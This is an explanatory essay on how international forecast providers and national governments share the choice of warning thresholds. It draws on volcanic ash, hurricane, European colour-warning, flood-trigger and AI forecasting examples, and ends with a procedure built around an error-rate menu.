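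Since November 2025 the London and Toulouse centres have also published probabilities. For each point on a grid, they give the chance that ash will exceed 0.2, 2, 5 and 10 milligrams per cubic metre, in three-hour steps over the next 24 hours (ICAO, *Quantitative Volcanic Ash Concentration Information*, 2026). ICAO asked the other seven centres to start from 26 November 2026.

Airlines need information on several ash concentrations because engines tolerate different amounts. In 2017 Rolls-Royce told airlines that certain engine models could safely take a dose of 14.4 gram-seconds per cubic metre, according to ICAO's *Concept of Operations for Volcanic Hazard Information for International Air Navigation* (2026). Dose is concentration multiplied by time, so an hour at 4 milligrams per cubic metre (4 × 3,600 seconds) and two hours at 2 milligrams both reach that limit. A flight that spends 30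 minutes in ash at 2 milligrams takes in a quarter of that dose. An airline whose engine manufacturer has published no safe dose may prefer to avoid all detectable ash.

ICAO leaves the probability threshold to the users. It expects planning software to choose routes according to each airline's own limits, and AI and other automation to take over much of the forecasters' manual work. An airline profits from flying, while its passengers bear much of the danger, so the arrangement depends on regulators checking the airline's choice. Few aircraft carry instruments that measure ash, so regulators will have limited data for checking it.

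### Atlantic hurricanes

Hurricane warnings have combined a shared forecast with national decisions for almost half a century. The US National Hurricane Center in Miami forecasts the storms, and governments around the Caribbean issue warnings for their own territory. WMO's *Regional association IV hurricane operational plan* (2007) traces the written arrangement to a meeting in San Juan in May 1978, where the region's hurricane committee drew up a plan assigning responsibility for observations, forecasts and warnings. Thirty members received invitations to the committee's 2026 session. WMO's *Forty-eighth session of the RA IV Hurricane Committee (HC-48)* (2025) shows that most are Caribbean and Latin American countries and territories, and that the others include the United States, France and the Netherlands.

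The plan standardises the terms. According to the Government of Sint Maarten's *Remain Vigilant and Monitor MDS Weather Reports*, a hurricane watch means that hurricane conditions are possible and that winds of tropical-storm strength could begin within 48 hours. A hurricane warning means that hurricane conditions are expected and that those winds could begin within 36 hours. The hazard threshold for a hurricane is also the same everywhere, at sustained winds of 119 kilometres per hour. But because "possible" and "expected" are not numerical probabilities, each government decides how likely a hurricane must be before it issues a warning, and for which stretch of coast.

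To do this well, a government needs to know the chance of hurricane winds at its coast, which the centre publishes, and to estimate how long people need to reach shelter. A country that must bring people in from small islands may need to warn earlier than one with good roads. The centre lists each government's watches and warnings in its public bulletins, so people see them beside the forecast. It also remains a national service, and the inland watches and warnings it added to its main forecast map in 2026 cover US states and territories (National Hurricane Center, 2026).

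Hurricane Melissa tested the arrangement in October 2025, when it became the strongest storm to hit Jamaica in nearly a century. In WMO's *48th session of the RA IV Hurricane Committee* (2026), WMO's head, Celeste Saulo, called the loss of life relatively low and credited accurate forecasts from Miami and the national services. She was speaking to the people who run the system, and nobody knows how many would have died with worse warnings. More than 40 people died in Haiti, mostly from flooding. That was about as many as in Jamaica, although the storm's centre missed Haiti. Both countries had the same forecasts from Miami, but Haiti had much less capacity to act on them.

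### Europe's colour map

Meteoalarm, a website that the European national weather services launched in 2007, shows warnings from more than 30 countries on one map. The countries all use the same colours, from green for no particular danger to yellow, orange and red. Each national service sets its own thresholds for these colours, and Meteoalarm makes no forecasts of its own.

The differences between countries can be sensible, since ten centimetres of snow can paralyse a city that rarely sees any but cause little disruption in Helsinki. Some differences come from method. The UK Met Office picks a colour by combining how likely the weather is with how much harm it would do, so a yellow warning can mean either that minor harm is likely or that severe harm is possible but unlikely. Services that use fixed wind speeds or rainfall totals mean something different by yellow.

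When an orange warning stops at a border, a reader can't tell whether the storm weakens there or the rules change. In 2012, researchers at the Dutch weather service found unrealistically large differences between neighbouring countries in their wind thresholds and in how often they issued warnings. They proposed one return period for each colour across Europe, so that the wind speed that triggers an orange warning would still vary with the local climate but would be equally rare everywhere. This would remove the arbitrary jumps at borders, although equally rare winds can do more damage in some places than in others.

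Meteoalarm lets each government choose its own balance between false alarms and missed events. Governments have to agree only on what people should do at each colour, which is easier than agreeing on thresholds.

### What negotiation can and cannot settle

A common rule suits a decision that cannot be split, such as whether EFAS sends one email about a cross-border river to every partner. But when countries need different thresholds, a common one is wrong for some of them. Suppose five countries would do best with probability thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 50%. In a majority vote, 15% beats each of the others, and the two countries that wanted 40% or more get many alerts that cost them more than they save.

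Consensus protects those two countries, but it also lets any single member block a change, so the existing threshold tends to stay in place. Members of the Pacific tsunami system took seven years to reach their 2014 agreement, and they did so by letting each country choose its own alert level. Negotiators also need to know how much misses and false alarms harm each member. Without those figures, whichever complaints arrive are likely to determine the threshold, as happened with EFAS's flash-flood threshold.

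### Triggers that release money

Aid agencies used to raise money after a disaster, but many now agree beforehand which forecast will release money, who will provide it, and what it will pay for. The National Center for Disaster Preparedness' *AI for Early Warning Systems and Anticipatory Action* describes how partners can choose this trigger by testing past forecasts against different assumptions about the cost of acting and the loss from doing nothing.

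In 2020 the UN's emergency fund, CERF, backed such a plan for the Jamuna, one of Bangladesh's largest rivers. It had two stages:

- **Readiness:** The global flood system GloFAS gives a chance of more than 50% that the river will stay above its 5-year flow for three days, with up to ten days' notice.
- **Action:** Bangladesh's own flood centre forecasts, five days ahead, that the water will rise more than 0.85 metres above the official danger level.

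The shared provider's forecast therefore started the preparations, but a national forecast had to confirm the danger before aid went out. The river forecasts met the first condition on 4 July 2020 and the second on 11 July. The fund provided about 5.2 million dollars, and the World Food Programme sent 4,500 taka (about 53 dollars) by phone to more than 23,000 households. Severe floods followed. Oxford economists later compared these households with similar ones that had not received the money. Recipients were 36% less likely to have gone a whole day without eating during the flood, and they were still eating better three months later. The households were not randomly assigned to receive the money, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the effect.

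The plan released money again in July 2024, but two activations are too few to estimate a false alarm ratio. Its main gap was geographical. In June 2022, floods in Sylhet, in the north-east, affected about seven million people, but the Jamuna trigger could not release money for them because Sylhet lies on a different river system.

The 50% threshold looks high for cash aid, where a false alarm wastes little. But money a funder spends on a flood that never comes is not available for the next one, so a limited budget pushes the threshold up even when the families receiving aid would prefer a lower one.

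AI forecasts make it possible to set triggers for smaller areas. Diaz and Royz report in *Advanced Flood Hub features for aid organizations and governments* that the charity GiveDirectly used Google's forecasts in Nigeria to start payments village by village, and that cash arrived at least five to seven days before the flood peak in September and October 2024. In Bangladesh, GiveDirectly tried village triggers in place of the usual district ones. A village trigger wastes less money on dry places, but it needs a forecast that is reliable for a single village, which is hard to check without a gauge. Diaz and Royz published their account for Google, whose charitable arm paid for the Nigerian project. They do not say how many villages flooded without a payment.

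### Countries without forecasters

The right to choose a threshold is of little use to a country that has nobody to set one. Some small countries and territories have handed the job of issuing warnings to a neighbour. Antigua and Barbuda's weather service issues hurricane warnings for nearby islands such as Montserrat and Anguilla. The US weather office in Guam has issued typhoon watches and warnings for Palau, the Federated States of Micronesia and the Marshall Islands. The neighbour's forecasters supply the expertise, but local officials can still tell them how long an evacuation takes.

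Choosing a threshold also takes less technical skill than making a forecast. A disaster officer who has never run a weather model may know better than any provider how many buses work and what a lost market day costs. The look-up tables in the Pacific tsunami guide are based on the same division of labour.

If a country doesn't choose a threshold, the provider's default applies, as with the danger levels on Google's Flood Hub. The default should suit the countries least likely to change it. In the two-country example, 40% was the best single threshold for both countries together. Suppose country B has a large weather service and country A has no one available to choose a threshold. If the default is 40%, A keeps it and pays 340 instead of 280. If the default is 10%, A keeps it and B switches to 40%, which gives each country its best result. A low default would be wrong if few people in A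 could act on an alert, so the provider needs at least a rough idea of conditions there.

Outside money can help countries build their own warning services. CREWS (2026), an international fund for the least developed countries and small island states, has raised 142.4 million dollars since 2015. Its 29 current projects average about 4.3 million dollars each, which can pay for equipment and training but not a large permanent staff. On Sint Maarten, the Dutch part of a Caribbean island, a rebuilding programme has tested mobile phone alerts and plans five automatic weather stations, two more rain gauges and a sea-level monitor, according to the World Bank's *Better Signals, Stronger Services* (2026).

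### Two alarms on one river

If the country on one bank of a river warns at a 10% chance of flooding and the country on the other warns at 40%, a 20% forecast sets off sirens on only one side. People who can see across the river may conclude that one of the governments is wrong.

Sint Maarten and the French territory of Saint-Martin have this problem on land because they share an island. The Dutch side uses the hurricane watch and warning, while the French side uses colour levels. People cross the open border every day, and the two sides share a lagoon where boats have sheltered from storms. Caribbean Focus reports that the French authorities may allow a last bridge opening for boats up to the orange level if the wind is below 25 knots, and that they are sharing their protocols with the Dutch side. After Hurricane Irma in 2017, Abebe, Medina Peña and Vojinovic found in *Strengthening Sint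 Maarten* that the Dutch side needed to improve how it issued warnings and carried out evacuations. This does not show that the difference between the two systems caused those problems.

People accept different thresholds on either side of a border more easily when they know the reason. The authorities can tell them, for example, "The far bank is leaving now because its only road floods first." Both authorities can also use the same colours, tell each other before they issue an alert, and publish a single map, as Meteoalarm does.

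A common threshold is better where people cannot tell whose alarm they are hearing, as in a town that straddles the border. In the Chinese experiments, participants tended to follow the higher of two conflicting warnings. If people near a border do the same, the lower threshold will in effect apply on both banks, so the two governments would do better to agree on one threshold for that stretch of river and keep their own elsewhere.

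### Free systems and dependence

A free foreign system can discourage a government from paying for its own, and the provider can change or withdraw it. Such help can extend to advice on how to respond, as with MAZU, China's AI-based warning platform. When Tropical Cyclone Maila approached Papua New Guinea in April 2026, Chinese meteorologists sent its weather service a report with recommendations for preparedness and emergency response, according to Liu (2026), in *Can AI Help the World Prepare for Extreme Weather?*. A Papua New Guinean forecaster praised the report for saving work on impact assessments. The account comes from Chinese state media. A weather service that receives finished recommendations may lose practice in making the judgements it would need to make if the recommendations stopped.

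Dependence on other providers carries the same risk. In June 2025 the US government gave hurricane forecasters only days' notice that it would stop supplying data from a group of military weather satellites, then postponed the cut. Google switched off its earthquake alerts in Brazil after one mistake.

Countries can protect themselves by using more than one provider, as the Indian Ocean tsunami system does, or by running an open model on their own computers. AI makes the second option cheaper. In WMO's *AI in Disaster Resilience* (2026), Saulo said that many AI systems can now produce high-quality forecasts with far less computing power than traditional models, which could let many more countries produce their own forecasts. A written agreement can also require a long notice period and a copy of the country's thresholds and records in a format another system can read.

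#### The position of the World Meteorological Organization

In the same July 2026 speech, Saulo said that AI should support national weather and river services, not replace them. She argued that people trust official warnings because they come from public institutions that know the local risks and answer to the communities they serve. These services are WMO's members, so it has an interest in protecting their role. In WMO's *Fostering global cooperation on AI for early warning systems* (2026), another senior official, Véronique Bouchet, took the same position and added that wider use of AI in disaster work will depend on closer cooperation with private companies.

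WMO also consulted its members before a UN dialogue on how to govern AI. Their most consistent message was that equity of access must remain central if AI is to strengthen warning services that countries own themselves. A weather service with access to a forecast does not necessarily control the alarm threshold, so it could issue an official warning in its own name at a probability that a foreign developer chose. Amendments to WMO's technical regulations, which take effect in January 2027, clarify who is responsible for which early warning services.

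Governments differ in how much control they want. The National Center for Disaster Preparedness reports that some welcome alerts that Google sends directly to the public, while others prefer to build Google's models into their own forecasting or keep full control over who receives an alert. A provider can offer all three options and let each government choose. The World Food Programme's Isaac Obai argues that nobody can put an AI forecast into practice without working with the national service.

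### A workable procedure

The provider can publish a set of possible error rates for each country, and each country can choose among them according to its own costs. Both sides can then record the choice and review it after events.

The menu should show what each lower threshold adds, because averages hide it. For the two-country example, it would look like this.

| Days that bring an alert | Extra floods caught | Extra false alarms | Extra false alarms per extra flood caught |
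|---|---|---|---|
| Only days with a 60% forecast | 24 | 16 | 0.7 |
| Also days with a 20% forecast | 12 | 48 | 4 |
| Also days with a 2% forecast | 18 | 882 | 49 |

An alert before a flood saves L − C, and a false alarm costs C. A country should keep lowering its threshold as long as each extra flood caught brings fewer than L/C − 1 extra false alarms. That limit is 9 for country A and 1.5 for country B, so A should accept the first two rows and B only the first. Officials can also choose a row directly, without putting a price on lives. An official who accepts four extra false alarms to catch one more flood is treating a missed flood as at least five times as bad as an alert.

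EFAS developers have tried the first step for Europe as a whole by counting hits, misses and false alarms for four flash-flood rules. They did not publish a separate set of options for each country, and they recommended the rule themselves. ICAO plans to regularly publish statistics on how well ash forecasts perform.

The Uganda Red Cross has tried a version of the second step. In a pilot project, disaster managers considered how often they were willing to act in vain for each kind of aid, and researchers then found the GloFAS probability that matched the answer. This method suits cheap, specific actions. For a city evacuation, elected officials and the people who would have to leave need to be asked how often they are willing to act in vain.

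Recording the decision is the easiest step. The Jamuna plan put its trigger numbers in writing before the flood season, and Eurocontrol's maps show airlines each state's ash policy. A useful record would also name the official who approved the threshold, the version of the model behind the menu, and an expiry date for the choice. The expiry date would prompt a discussion every few years, even of a default that nobody has looked at.

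The hurricane committee has long practised the fourth step. WMO's *RA IV Hurricane Committee* lists a yearly review of the operational plan among the committee's duties, with any amendments going to the president of the regional association for approval. This review covers shared procedures but doesn't require each government to publish its hits, misses and false alarms, which a country would need to find out whether its own threshold was too high.

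No shared provider seems to have carried out all four steps for each country it serves. AI systems make the review more urgent because developers can replace a model within months. A 40% threshold may then lead to a different number of missed floods, even though no official has changed it. Before the switch, the provider would have to re-run past forecasts with the new model and send every country a new menu.
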